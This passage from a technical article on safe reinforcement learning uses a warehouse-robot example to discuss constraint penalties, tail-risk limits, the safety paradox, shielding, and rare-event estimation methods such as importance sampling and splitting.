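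Larger batches help because the policy no longer reacts to each small sample. With 2,000 trips per batch and a collision risk of 0.2% per trip, only 1.8% of batches have no collisions, and the noise in the measured risk is about as large as its excess over the limit. Reducing the noise to a third of the excess takes about 18,000 trips per update, or about a year of driving for one robot at 50 trips a day. A simulator can supply that many, but the penalty for a collision then stays the same for 18,000 trips, even if the policy has become dangerous.

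Smoothing similarly reduces noise but delays the response to changes in risk. If the program keeps a running average that gives 10% weight to the newest batch and 90% to the previous average, the standard deviation with batches of 200 trips falls from 0.32 points to about 0.07. However, the average takes seven batches, or 1,400 trips, to reflect half of a sudden change in risk.

A third remedy comes from control engineering. The usual update makes the price a running sum of past excesses, so a price that has climbed too high comes down only after a long run of rates below the limit. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control of the price. If e is the latest excess and Δ is the increase in the rate since the previous batch, its basic form is

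$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\,e + K_I \sum e + K_D\,\Delta\Big)$$

The proportional term responds to the current excess over the limit and falls to zero when the excess does, which dampens the swings. The integral term is the usual running sum of the excess. The derivative term raises the penalty when the violation rate is climbing, even before the rate passes the limit.

PID control corrects swings caused by delay, but not the noise that comes from estimating a rare violation rate from few trips. A single collision in 200 trips directly changes the proportional term. The derivative term compares two noisy rates, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, larger than that of either rate alone. When violations are this rare, PID control also needs smoothed rates or large batches.

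### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, applies the limit directly to each update instead of maintaining a running penalty weight for violations. Each update seeks the policy change with the highest predicted reward that keeps predicted violations within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) describes how such methods approximate reward and violations near the current policy and shorten a proposed step if it fails a check. If the policy is already over the limit and no permitted step can bring it back, the algorithm takes a step aimed only at reducing violations.

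The algorithm recomputes the trade-off between reward and safety at each update, so old errors in the penalty weight cannot build up. The result still depends on the latest batch of data. If that batch contains no collisions, the measured violation is zero, and the data give little indication of which actions would raise it. Unless a safety critic trained on earlier collisions provides that information, the update mostly increases reward.

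### Limits on the worst episodes

As Tetteh and Fleming's tests showed, a policy can meet a budget on average while its worst episodes cost several times as much. A designer can limit those episodes directly with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t\Big\{\,t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(C - t,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

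The best value of t is the cost that separates the worst episodes from the rest. The second term then adds the average amount by which the worst episodes' costs exceed t.

Limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of trips adds nothing to a limit on collision risk if a collision ends the trip and has a cost of 1, and all other trips have a cost of 0. At a risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the worst 1% of trips end in a collision, so their average cost is 0.1. Limiting that average to 0.1 is therefore the same as limiting the risk to 0.1%.

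CVaR matters when some failures are worse than others. Of the two policies compared earlier, one has ten contact steps in 1% of its trips and the other has one contact step in 10% of its trips. Both average 0.1 contact steps per trip, but in the worst 1% of trips the first policy averages ten and the second averages one. A limit of five on the average for the worst 1% rules out the first policy, even though it is ten times less likely to make any contact. Because CVaR limits the severity of the worst trips, an operator who also cares how often failures happen needs a separate limit on their probability.

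Estimating the tail takes many episodes because most episodes fall outside it. In a batch of 200 trips, the worst 1% is only two trips. Suppose one trip in 1,000 has a crash with a cost of 100, and all other trips have a cost of 0. The true average cost of the worst 1% is 10. However, about 82% of batches contain no crash and give an estimate of 0, while a batch with one crash gives 50. The estimate is also slightly too low on average, because the formula picks the t that minimises the result for the sample.

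Some methods fit a curve to the highest costs seen so far and extrapolate from it. How well this works depends on having enough high costs to fit. In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that direct estimates of the tail of the cost distribution are unstable during training because every update changes that distribution.

### Comparing episodes with a safe reference

Chemingui and colleagues' method instead compares all recent episode costs with a distribution that the designer considers safe. It divides each episode's cost by the budget and counts anything over budget as 1. The designer specifies what share of episodes should have no cost, what share may exceed the budget, and how the costs in between should be spread. After each batch, the method computes

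$$U = R + k\,D$$

where R is the risk under the safe reference, D measures how far the observed costs depart from it in a harmful way, and k sets how cautious the test is. If U is within the permitted risk, the next update pursues reward. If not, it only reduces cost. The method never adds reward and cost together, so it needs no price on violations.

For costs between 0 and the budget, D uses an identity that the statistician Charles Stein introduced in 1972. If p is the reference density, then for any suitable smooth function f,

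$$E_p\left[f'(C) + f(C)\,\frac{p'(C)}{p(C)}\right] = 0$$

because multiplying the bracket by p gives the derivative of f·p, which integrates to zero. When the costs come from a different distribution, some functions f give an average other than zero, and the size of the largest departure measures the mismatch. The calculation needs only a sample of costs and the formula for p, so the program does not have to estimate the distribution of the policy's costs.

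Chemingui and colleagues tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. They trained each algorithm six times, for 10 million steps each. EVO, one of the comparison methods, fits a curve to extreme costs. The first number in each cell is the share of episodes within budget during the last fifth of training, and the second is the average reward in those episodes:

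| Task | Constrained policy optimization | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 25.8%; 19.21 | 98.8%; 3.68 | 98.7%; 9.77 |
| Point robot, circle | 77.5%; 47.16 | 99.0%; 44.27 | 99.2%; 46.15 |
| Car, reach goals | 25.7%; 22.86 | 99.7%; 3.23 | 99.8%; 12.65 |
| Car, circle | 57.8%; 18.24 | 99.5%; 15.64 | 99.7%; 16.77 |

SteinGate kept about as many episodes within budget as EVO and earned more reward on every task. The comparison with constrained policy optimization is less direct because that algorithm limits the average cost rather than the share of episodes over budget. On the two goal tasks, staying within budget reduced SteinGate's reward by about half.

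The method also worked with as few as eight episodes per update, though with more variation, because cost builds up gradually in these tasks and episodes that come close to the budget give a warning before many exceed it. If the warehouse robot records only whether a trip ended in a collision, there are no intermediate costs to give that warning. D then depends only on how far the collision rate exceeds the permitted share, and the noise described above returns. If collisions occur at the operator's limit, a batch of 32 trips has only a 3% chance of containing one. To benefit from the method, the operator would need a graded cost, such as how close the robot came to people and shelves.

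Chemingui and colleagues also prove that an update keeps the risk within its limit with high probability, but this guarantee requires far more data than their experiments used. With 32 episodes and 95% confidence, their formula's bound on the error in U is at least 0.55, although the risk itself cannot exceed 1. Reducing the part of the bound that comes from the limited number of episodes to 0.001 would take nearly 10 million episodes per update.

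### Claims of zero violations

In Geibel and Wysotzki's tests, the safest controllers that observed the tank level had an estimated 100% probability of keeping it in range. If that estimate also comes from 1,000 runs per controller, each controller could still have a 0.3% risk of letting the level leave the range, by the rule of three.

Li and colleagues study agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. They prove that, with high probability, every policy such an agent runs while learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. They call this zero constraint violation, though individual trips can still end in a collision.

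The proof relies on a policy that the designer already knows to be safe. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses at random between this policy and the new one it is learning. If γ is the known cost of the safe policy, τ is the limit and u is an upper bound on the cost of the new policy, the agent uses the safe policy with probability

$$\psi = \frac{u-\tau}{u-\gamma}$$

whenever u is above the limit. Suppose the warehouse has a slow policy with a known risk of 0.02%. At first, nothing rules out that the new policy collides on every trip, so u is 100% and the new policy may drive only one trip in 1,250. If experience lowers u to 1%, it may drive about one trip in 12. Even if the new policy did crash every time at first, the overall risk would be 0.1%, and the theorem would count no violation.

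If the designer has a safe policy but does not know its cost, the agent first runs that policy repeatedly to measure it. These episodes also meet the limit. The agent may exceed the limit only if no safe policy is known, during an initial search for one. The total excess during this search has an upper bound that does not keep growing with the length of later training, and every policy after the search is safe in the same sense.

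These guarantees require a great deal of data when the limit is as low as the warehouse's. If the operator did not know the slow policy's risk of 0.02%, Li and colleagues' formula would allow up to about 300 million trips to measure it at 95% confidence. The counting tests described earlier need thousands. The formula allows so many because its proof uses an inequality that holds for any costs between 0 and a maximum, so the number of trips doesn't fall when collisions are rare. One term in the bound on lost reward contains the factor 1/(τ − γ)², which is about 1.6 million here. Both figures are worst cases, and an agent might do much better in practice.

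Lin and colleagues report a violation probability of "precisely zero" in two simulated tasks. They wrote each task as a finite model and computed the probability of every outcome over up to 60 decisions. The result is exact for the model and does not come from counting episodes, so the rule of three does not apply. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid with three hazardous cells. In the other, a car had to get around a row of hazards, and they reduced this task to 169 safe states and one unsafe state.

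In both models, the agent could choose an emergency mode called Shield, which never lets it enter an unsafe state from a safe one. The agent had to learn to use Shield, but the designers had ensured that a perfectly safe choice existed. A real warehouse may not offer any action as safe. Lin and colleagues prove that their algorithm eventually finds a perfectly safe choice if one exists and certain other conditions hold. They state that this guarantee does not cover exploration during training or a policy obtained after limited training. In their experiments, the agent picked its emergency mode at random in 10% of training steps, and the alternative to Shield could lead into a hazard.

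## Why risk estimates can get worse as the agent gets safer

Successful training makes collisions rarer, but the safety critic learns mainly from collisions. Suppose the critic trains on the robot's latest 10,000 trips, or 2 million steps. This table shows how many collisions those trips contain on average, and how far the measured collision rate typically lies from the true risk:

| Risk of the policy | Expected collisions | Typical error in percentage points | Typical error as a share of the risk |
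|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.03 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.01 | 100% |

As the policy gets safer, the error in its estimated risk grows relative to the risk but shrinks in percentage points. An operator who only wants to know whether the whole policy's risk stays under 0.1% is therefore better off with the safer policy. However, risk estimates can get worse for individual actions that the policy no longer takes.

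Suppose driving fast past a pallet carries a 5% risk of collision. An early policy does it in 1,000 of its 10,000 trips and collides about 50 times. The critic learns that driving fast is dangerous, and training makes the policy slow down. A later policy drives fast in only ten of 10,000 trips, and there is a 60% chance that none of those ten ends in a collision. If the critic keeps training on these trips alone, its risk estimate for driving fast drifts towards zero. The policy then starts driving fast again, and collisions return until the critic has relearned the danger.

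Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues observed this cycle in deep Q-networks, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to learn the value of each action (*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, 2016). In one test, the agent earned more reward the higher it stood on a hill, but died if it went over the edge at the top. It soon learned to turn back in time, but with further training it began moving uphill from every position and fell off again. In another test, where the agent balanced a pole on a cart, failures settled at a constant rate instead of disappearing. A large penalty for failure doesn't solve the problem, because it has no effect once the failures have dropped out of the stored experience.

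### What blocked actions leave unknown

An action filter removes the same kind of data from the start. Collisions eventually correct a risk estimate that is too low, but if the estimate is too high, the filter blocks the action, so the error remains.

The policy also lacks this information. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent behind a filter never receives the negative reward for an unsafe action, so the action may look harmless and stay in the final policy. They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, with a filter that used a model of the game to compute the risk of each action over the next few steps.

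Agents did better during training with the filter than without it. In most experiments, however, agents trained with the filter ended up with less safe policies than agents trained without it, even when the filter gave a negative reward for each blocked action. The results suggest that an agent trained with a filter still needs it after training.

Risk estimates also depend on which action the training program records after an intervention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises that the critic should learn from the action the agent carried out, not only from the one it proposed. Suppose the robot proposes driving fast, the fallback policy brakes, and the program records fast driving without a collision. A safety critic trained on such records will learn to rate fast driving as safe. The relabelling in *Recovery RL* does not conflict with this advice, because it was used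 to train the main policy, not the critic.

Frequent interventions can also destabilise training. In experiments in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), the critic's loss gradually diverged when a safe controller kept taking over abruptly. The paper attributes this to the data shifting suddenly between the two controllers' behaviour.

In a simulator, the designer can recover the missing outcomes by letting a random share of the blocked actions go ahead. If one in 20 goes ahead and each result gets 20 times the usual weight in the critic's training, the data represent all blocked actions. Even so, out of 10,000 blocked actions with a true risk of 0.4%, only about 500 would go ahead, and they would produce about two collisions.

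### Two theorems about the safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this cycle the safety paradox and analyse it mathematically. They measure risk by

$$F^{\pi}(x) = E\big[\gamma^{N}\mid x_0=x\big]$$

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This is the discounted risk that a safety critic learns through its recursion. For their proofs, they estimate it more simply, by running the policy K times from state x and averaging γ^N.

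One theorem bounds the expected relative error of that average:

$$E\left[\left|\frac{\hat F-F}{F}\right|\right]\;\le\;\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises, γ^μ falls and the bound grows.

The other theorem shows that σ grows as well. Let D be the distance to a violation, and call policy π′ safer than π if its next step is less likely to reduce that distance. Then

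$$P\big(D(x'_{\pi'})<D(x)\big)\le P\big(D(x'_{\pi})<D(x)\big)\ \text{in all states considered}\ \Rightarrow\ \sigma_{\pi'}^2\ge\sigma_{\pi}^2$$

This applies only to states far from a violation, and only if both policies reduce the distance with a probability of at least 50%. It also requires technical conditions, such as a limit on how much the distance can change per step. Together, the theorems imply that the error bound rises as the policy gets safer.

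A rising upper bound does not prove that the error itself rises. The paper's own example, a random walk, can be used to compare the two. At each step, the agent moves one place towards the violation with probability p and otherwise one place away. The table assumes a start ten places away, 100 runs and γ = 0.97, the discount factor in the paper's experiments:

| | p = 0.75 | p = 0.55 (safer) |
|---|---|---|
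| Mean number of steps to a violation | 20 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 7.7 | 99.5 |
| Discounted risk F | 56% | 19% |
| Typical relative error | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| Bound on the relative error | 13% | about 19,000% |

The error grows about fivefold, but the bound grows about 1,500-fold. With unlimited runs, the error would fall to zero, but the bound for the safer policy would stay near 19,000% because the bound's last term doesn't depend on K.

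A more serious limitation is that both theorems require μ and σ to be finite, so they cover only states from which a violation is certain to happen eventually. At its limit, the warehouse robot completes 999 of 1,000 trips without a collision. N is infinite on those trips, so its mean is not finite. The theorems also exclude a random-walk agent with p = 0.4, which has only a 1.7% chance of ever reaching the violation. The paradox matters most for agents like these that are almost safe, and for them the growing relative error of a simple count is a better argument for it.

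The proofs also contain two mistakes. In the random walk, the variance of N should be the variance for one place multiplied by the number of places, but the paper multiplies by the square of that number. This would make the variance in the table's right-hand column ten times too large, so the table uses the corrected value. The proof about σ changes the policy in one state at a time and assumes that the variance from every other state stays the same. But the variance from a state further away can also change if the agent has to pass through the changed state, as it does in the random walk. Direct calculation confirms the conclusion for the random walk, but the general proof has a gap.

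### A policy that seeks violations

Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration, trains a second policy to cause violations, so that the critic has more of them to learn from. It works as follows:

1. The main policy learns to increase reward wherever its critic estimates a discounted risk of at most 0.1. Elsewhere, it learns only to reduce the risk.
2. The violation-seeking policy has its own critic and learns to maximise E[γ^N], which means reaching a violation as soon as possible.
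3. When the critic rates more than 95% of recent samples as safe, the violation-seeking policy collects half of the new data. Otherwise, the main policy collects all of it. The total number of steps stays the same.
4. Training penalises the two policies for drifting apart. It measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities, and adjusts the penalty like a price on violations.
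5. Importance weights correct for the mixture of data.

For an action at step t of an episode that the violation-seeking policy π_d collected, the weight towards the main policy π_p is

$$w_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_p(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_d(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

Suppose the only dangerous choice in the warehouse is driving fast past the pallet, which carries a 5% risk of a collision. The main policy does it in 2% of trips and the violation-seeking policy in 40%. In 1,000 trips, the main policy would collide about once and the violation-seeking policy about 20 times. Each of the 20 collisions has a weight of 0.02/0.40, or 0.05, so together they count as one. Both sets of trips therefore imply a 0.1% risk for the main policy, but the estimate from the violation-seeking policy is less noisy because it draws on 20 collisions instead of one.

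Multiplying ratios over a long episode can make the weights extremely small. If a typical ratio is 0.95, the weight after 200 steps is about 0.00004. Most late samples then count for almost nothing, and a few rare ones count for a great deal. Keeping the policies close is supposed to prevent this, but the paper's limit on the divergence is 5, which allows a typical ratio of e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, at every step. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights stay usable, which has to be tested. In experiments, a limit of 2 worked about as well as 5, while a limit of 10 raised the average cost twentyfold, mostly because of one task.

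### Evidence from 14 simulated tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In eight, a simple robot had to navigate among hazards, and in the other six, simulated animals or humanoids had to move without exceeding a speed limit. They trained each algorithm five times per task, for 2 million steps. On average, their method had the lowest cost of the nine algorithms they compared, and its reward was almost tied for the highest.

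One of the nine was the same algorithm without the violation-seeking policy. In the last tenth of its training, violating samples made up less than 1% of its stored data in nearly all tasks. The version with the violation-seeking policy stored about ten times as many violating samples in most tasks. In four of the tasks, Yang and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates for 100,000 states with values computed from recorded episodes. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the violation-seeking policy and spread more widely without it.

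The main policy also became safer. The table shows the average number of violating steps per episode at the end of training, with the standard deviation over the five runs:

| Task | Without violation-seeking policy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| Point robot, push a box | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 |
| One-legged hopper, speed limit | 2.23 ± 3.15 | 0.33 ± 0.39 |
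| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

The improvement is clear for reaching goals but less certain for the other three tasks, because there were only five runs. On the pushing task, an algorithm with a fixed penalty did slightly better, at 0.38. Even 0.09 violating steps per episode is 90 times the average that would guarantee staying within the warehouse operator's limit.

The best evidence for this explanation is a test, run on eight tasks, that varied when the violation-seeking policy ran. As the required share of safe samples rose from 90% to 95% and 98%, the violation-seeking policy ran less often, and the main policy's average cost, relative to an algorithm without constraints, rose from 0.001 to 0.003 and 0.007. At 50%, the cost was 0.020, nearly all of it from one task, possibly because the data had shifted too far. This pattern fits the idea that scarce violations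 harm the policy, but the test does not separate the critic's errors from other effects of the extra exploration.

The method is designed to cause violations, so it belongs in a simulator. If the violation-seeking policy drove 5,000 of 10,000 training trips and collided in 10% of those, it would cause 500 collisions, while a policy at the operator's limit would cause about ten in all 10,000 trips. Yang and colleagues therefore intend the method for training in simulation, with only the finished policy put into use. If the robot continues to learn in the warehouse, collisions become scarce again and its risk estimates can get worse.

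### Making more of recorded violations

Without a simulator, a designer can try to keep old violations in the training data. Lipton and colleagues trained a separate network to predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps. They permanently stored the states that preceded past catastrophes and drew half of the network's training examples from that store. The main algorithm then subtracted a multiple of the predicted danger from its reward estimates.

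In the hill game, agents with this addition stopped dying. On the Atari game Seaquest, they earned more reward but lost lives about as often as before. Replaying catastrophes more often without the separate network didn't help. The network also had to detect danger early enough. In the pole task, the unsuccessful runs were those in which it detected danger only five steps ahead, too late for the agent to recover.

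Storing past violations is unlikely to break the cycle on its own. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the memory held 2 million steps, as many as the whole training run, so it apparently never discarded a violation. Yet the version without the violation-seeking policy still had occasional bursts of violations late in training.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) stored every catastrophic combination of state and action in a table and forbade the agent to repeat it. Robots in a fleet can share the table, so each avoids mistakes the others have made. The method assumes that there is a limited set of distinct states, but a warehouse robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same position and speed. It also assumes that the agent knows immediately which action was to blame. A strict ban suits actions that are certain to cause harm better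 than actions with a small risk, because one collision would permanently rule out an action with a 0.01% risk.

Rebalancing changes the training data so that rare unsafe cases carry more weight. Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, trained monitors to recognise when a simulated drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Their training data contained 76 safe stretches of flight for each unsafe one. Their method deliberately relabels some safe stretches as unsafe if the drone flew erratically. With z for how many standard deviations a stretch's predicted erraticness lies above the average for safe flight, the probability of relabelling is

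$$\max\big(0,\ \tanh(z-3)\big)$$

so a stretch at z = 3.5 has a 46% chance of a new label.

Over 30 training runs, the rebalanced monitor caught 81% of unsafe stretches, compared with 50% for the original, but the share of its alarms that were correct was 79%, down from 87%. That is an improvement if a missed obstacle is much worse than a false alarm. However, the test data contained one unsafe stretch for every 13 safe ones, while in the warehouse only one 25-step stretch in 8,000 would contain a collision. At the same error rates, the rebalanced monitor would raise about 160 false alarms there for each correct one, compared with about 90 for the original.

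Relabelling also inflates the estimated risk, just as training on a sample that is half failures does. If 1% of the warehouse's safe stretches were relabelled as unsafe, a monitor that matched the new labels perfectly would overstate the average risk by a factor of about 80. Ayotunde and colleagues did not measure calibration.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, worked with more than 10,000 safe samples for each unsafe one. They point out that repeating the rare cases can make a model memorise them, while discarding safe cases loses information. Their method first screens out obviously safe situations, then trains a classifier on the harder ones, and finally refines it using only episodes that ended in failure. In two simulated tasks, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker, it missed fewer failures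 and raised fewer false alarms than standard methods. But rebalancing only changes the weight of recorded failures and cannot supply kinds of failure that are missing from the data.

Data from simulators, older robots or earlier tasks can add new examples, but the agent still needs a safe starting point. Srinivasan and colleagues' guarantee for a pre-trained critic assumes that the initial policy already meets the risk limit. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound, the sampling error becomes small only after many samples from the previous policy, which a robot on its first trip does not have.

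### Whether an agent can be safe from its first step

*Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 dissertation by a different Yang, states that it is impossible to ensure safety during training without prior knowledge. A simple argument supports this. Suppose two warehouses look identical to a new robot, but the left aisle leads to a certain collision in the first and the right aisle does in the second. If the robot goes left with probability q, its risk is q in the first warehouse and 1 − q in the second, so in at least one of them it is 50% or more. A better learning algorithm cannot help, because the robot has nothing to learn from yet.

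The argument rules out a guarantee of safety, but it does not show that every such agent will cause harm. Shperberg and colleagues go further, saying that agents without this knowledge are sure to make catastrophic mistakes while learning anything meaningful. That is true only if the agent cannot find a useful policy without trying a catastrophic action. An agent may avoid such actions by luck, or because few mistakes in its environment are catastrophic.

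The claim also doesn't specify how much prior knowledge is enough. Könighofer and colleagues' filter needed a model of everything in the game that affected safety. Li and colleagues' method, which mixes a new policy with a proven one, needs only one policy known to be low-risk. A robot that knew only that being parked is safe could stay within its limit by staying parked, but it would learn nothing about driving. To learn safely, it needs some knowledge that links what it has tried to what it has not.

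Suppose engineers know that driving at 0.5 metres per second has a risk of 0.02% per trip, and assume that each extra 0.1 metres per second adds at most 0.01 percentage points. The robot can then go up to 1.3 metres per second within its 0.1% limit, without having tried that speed. To go faster, it must show that the risk at 1.3 metres per second is lower than this worst case. Showing that it is at most 0.05%, for example, would take about 6,000 trips without a collision. If the assumption is wrong, and the load starts to slip at 1.1 metres per second, the robot may exceed its limit before it has any data that would show the mistake.

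## Estimating events too rare to count

Suppose the warehouse robot has finished training and follows a fixed policy, colliding on about one trip in a million. Estimating that risk by counting, with a relative error of 10%, takes about 100 collisions, or 100 million trips. A simulator that completes one trip per second would need more than three years. Other methods need only thousands of trips, but each relies on an assumption to make up for the missing collisions.

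### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng call the underlying problem the curse of rarity. They analyse it for training, where a program uses a sample of data to estimate how to change the policy. They divide the data into normal events, which contribute nothing to that estimate on average, and critical events, which make up a small share ρ. Normal events still add noise. If a typical contribution is as large for normal events as for critical ones, then

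$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

where σ²_all is the variance per sample when the program averages everything, and σ²_critical is the variance when it sets the contribution of every normal event to zero. With one critical event in a million, the ordinary average has at least a million times the variance. Liu and Feng think the condition on typical contributions is most plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random.

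When the policy is fixed, clean trips add no such noise, because each one adds zero to the count, but they still take up nearly all the computing time. Concentrating on critical events helps in both cases, but someone has to identify them. Liu and Feng warn that training needs near misses that the vehicle handled well, as well as crashes. Even in a recording of a crash, the part before another driver does something dangerous may be of little use.

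### Making dangerous conditions more common

Importance sampling changes how often dangerous conditions occur in a simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf in one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the person 1% of the time. These two figures give a risk of one in a million. The tester can measure it as follows:

1. Make a person step out in half of the simulated trips, and leave the policy as it is.
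2. Give each trip an importance weight, which here is the probability of its conditions in the warehouse divided by their probability in the simulator. A trip in which a person steps out has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Any other trip has a weight of about 2.
3. Run 20,000 trips. A person steps out in about 10,000 of them, and the robot hits about 100 people.
4. Add the weights of the trips with a collision and divide by the number of trips. This gives 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million.

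In symbols, with W for the weight and C for the outcome of a trip (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise),

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W_t\,C_t$$

The relative error is about 10%, and the test takes 5,000 times fewer trips than counting.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, derive the best way to change the conditions when the tester controls only the start of each run. The tester should multiply the original frequency of each starting condition by a factor proportional to the square root of its probability of failure. If the robot is four times as likely to fail in a dark aisle as in a lit one, the tester should double the ratio of dark aisles to lit ones.

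The estimate is correct on average if every condition in which the robot can fail has some chance of appearing in the simulator, but a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose one trip in 10,000 also crosses a wet patch, where the robot skids into a shelf 2% of the time. The true risk is then three in a million. If the tester makes only people more common, 20,000 trips include about two wet patches. Around 98% of such tests give an estimate near one in a million, with an apparent relative error of 10%. In the other 2%, a single skid with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. An operator who runs one test will therefore probably see an estimate that looks precise but is a third of the true risk. If the simulator has no wet patches, every test misses the risk they add.

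Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used the same method to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a given question. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original. Their estimates matched those from plain counting, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They can also mix the original model into the altered one, so that every answer the original could give remains possible. This keeps the estimate correct on average but does not guarantee that a short test includes every kind of failure. In the wet-patch example, nobody stepped out on half the trips, and most tests still missed the skids.

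Importance sampling assumes that the tester knows roughly which conditions cause failures. To check this, the tester can repeat the measurement while making other conditions more common, such as wet floors, heavy loads or faulty sensors. If the estimates disagree by more than their stated errors, at least one test has missed something. The tester should also check whether a few heavily weighted collisions account for most of the estimate.

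The weights also depend on how common each condition is in reality. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating the Unseen* that driving simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently, so they don't produce dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility, at a realistic rate. If each of these occurs in 1% of trips, an independent simulator combines all three once in a million trips. If storms cause them together in one trip in 10,000, the simulated rate is 100 times too low, and importance weights based on it have the same error. The operator can check the simulated rates of such combinations against warehouse records, because the combinations are much more common than collisions.

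Liu and Feng add that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. This is why most vehicle tests of this kind cover only short stretches of road with few other road users.

### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Suppose the robot comes within 1 metre of a person in 1% of trips. It gets within 20 centimetres in 1% of the trips that come that close, and from there it makes contact 1% of the time. The risk is the product

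$$P(\text{contact}) = P(1\text{ m})\times P(20\text{ cm}\mid 1\text{ m})\times P(\text{contact}\mid 20\text{ cm}) = 0.01^3$$

The tester runs 10,000 trips and saves the simulator's complete state when the robot first comes within 1 metre, which happens on about 100 trips. The tester then starts 10,000 new runs from these saved states with fresh random numbers, and about 100 get within 20 centimetres. Another 10,000 runs, started from the states reached at 20 centimetres, produce about 100 contacts.

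Each of the three shares comes from about 100 events, so each has a relative error of about 10%. If the errors are independent, the relative error of the product is

$$\sqrt{3\times\frac{0.99}{10{,}000\times 0.01}} \approx 17\%$$

Plain counting would need about 34 million trips for the same precision, while splitting used 30,000 runs, most of which covered only part of a trip.

This is the ideal case. In practice, the runs are not fully independent, because many start from the same saved state. Suppose only 2% of the states at 1 metre are dangerous, because the robot is carrying a load that blocks its view, and half of the runs from those states get within 20 centimetres. The average over all states is still 1%. But 100 saved states include only about two dangerous ones on average, and there is a 13% chance that they include none. If they include none, the estimate will be zero, however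 many runs the tester starts from them. Repeating the whole procedure with new random numbers reveals this problem, because the results vary by much more than 17%.

Restarting also achieves nothing if all the randomness lies in the starting conditions, since the same start then leads to the same outcome. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, handle such a case with subset simulation, a form of splitting from 2001. They wanted to know how often a prompt makes a language model produce an extremely long or repetitive answer. They begin with random prompts, keep a fixed share p₀ with the most extreme answers, and make small random changes to those prompts. A change stays only if the new answer is still at least as extreme as the current threshold. The thresholds come from the data, so nobody has to choose them in advance. After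 m − 1 rounds, if n_F of the N current prompts reach the target, the estimate is

$$\hat p = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}$$

With p₀ = 0.1, five rounds and a final share of 20%, the estimate is two in a million. Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. But their random prompts come from a mathematical construction, so they describe the results as controlled reference measures, not rates to expect from real users.

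Splitting assumes that some measurable quantity changes on the way to every important kind of failure. Distance works for collisions that follow a gradual approach, but not for a box that falls from a shelf directly in front of the robot, because the trip looks ordinary until the box falls. Failures without warning appear in the first 10,000 runs only at their natural rate, so the test almost certainly misses them. The operator can check how many recorded collisions, from older robots or a simulator, passed through the intermediate stages.

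Subset simulation needs a graded score to define its intermediate levels. Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method with it because their tests recorded only whether the agent failed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to text. Its method regularly shifts samples towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It samples only from the original model, so it does not need an altered one.

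### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

An adversarial search looks for conditions that make an agent fail. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built one for agents that rarely failed. They trained a network to predict failures, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They also used the network's predictions to choose conditions for importance sampling, to estimate the failure rate.

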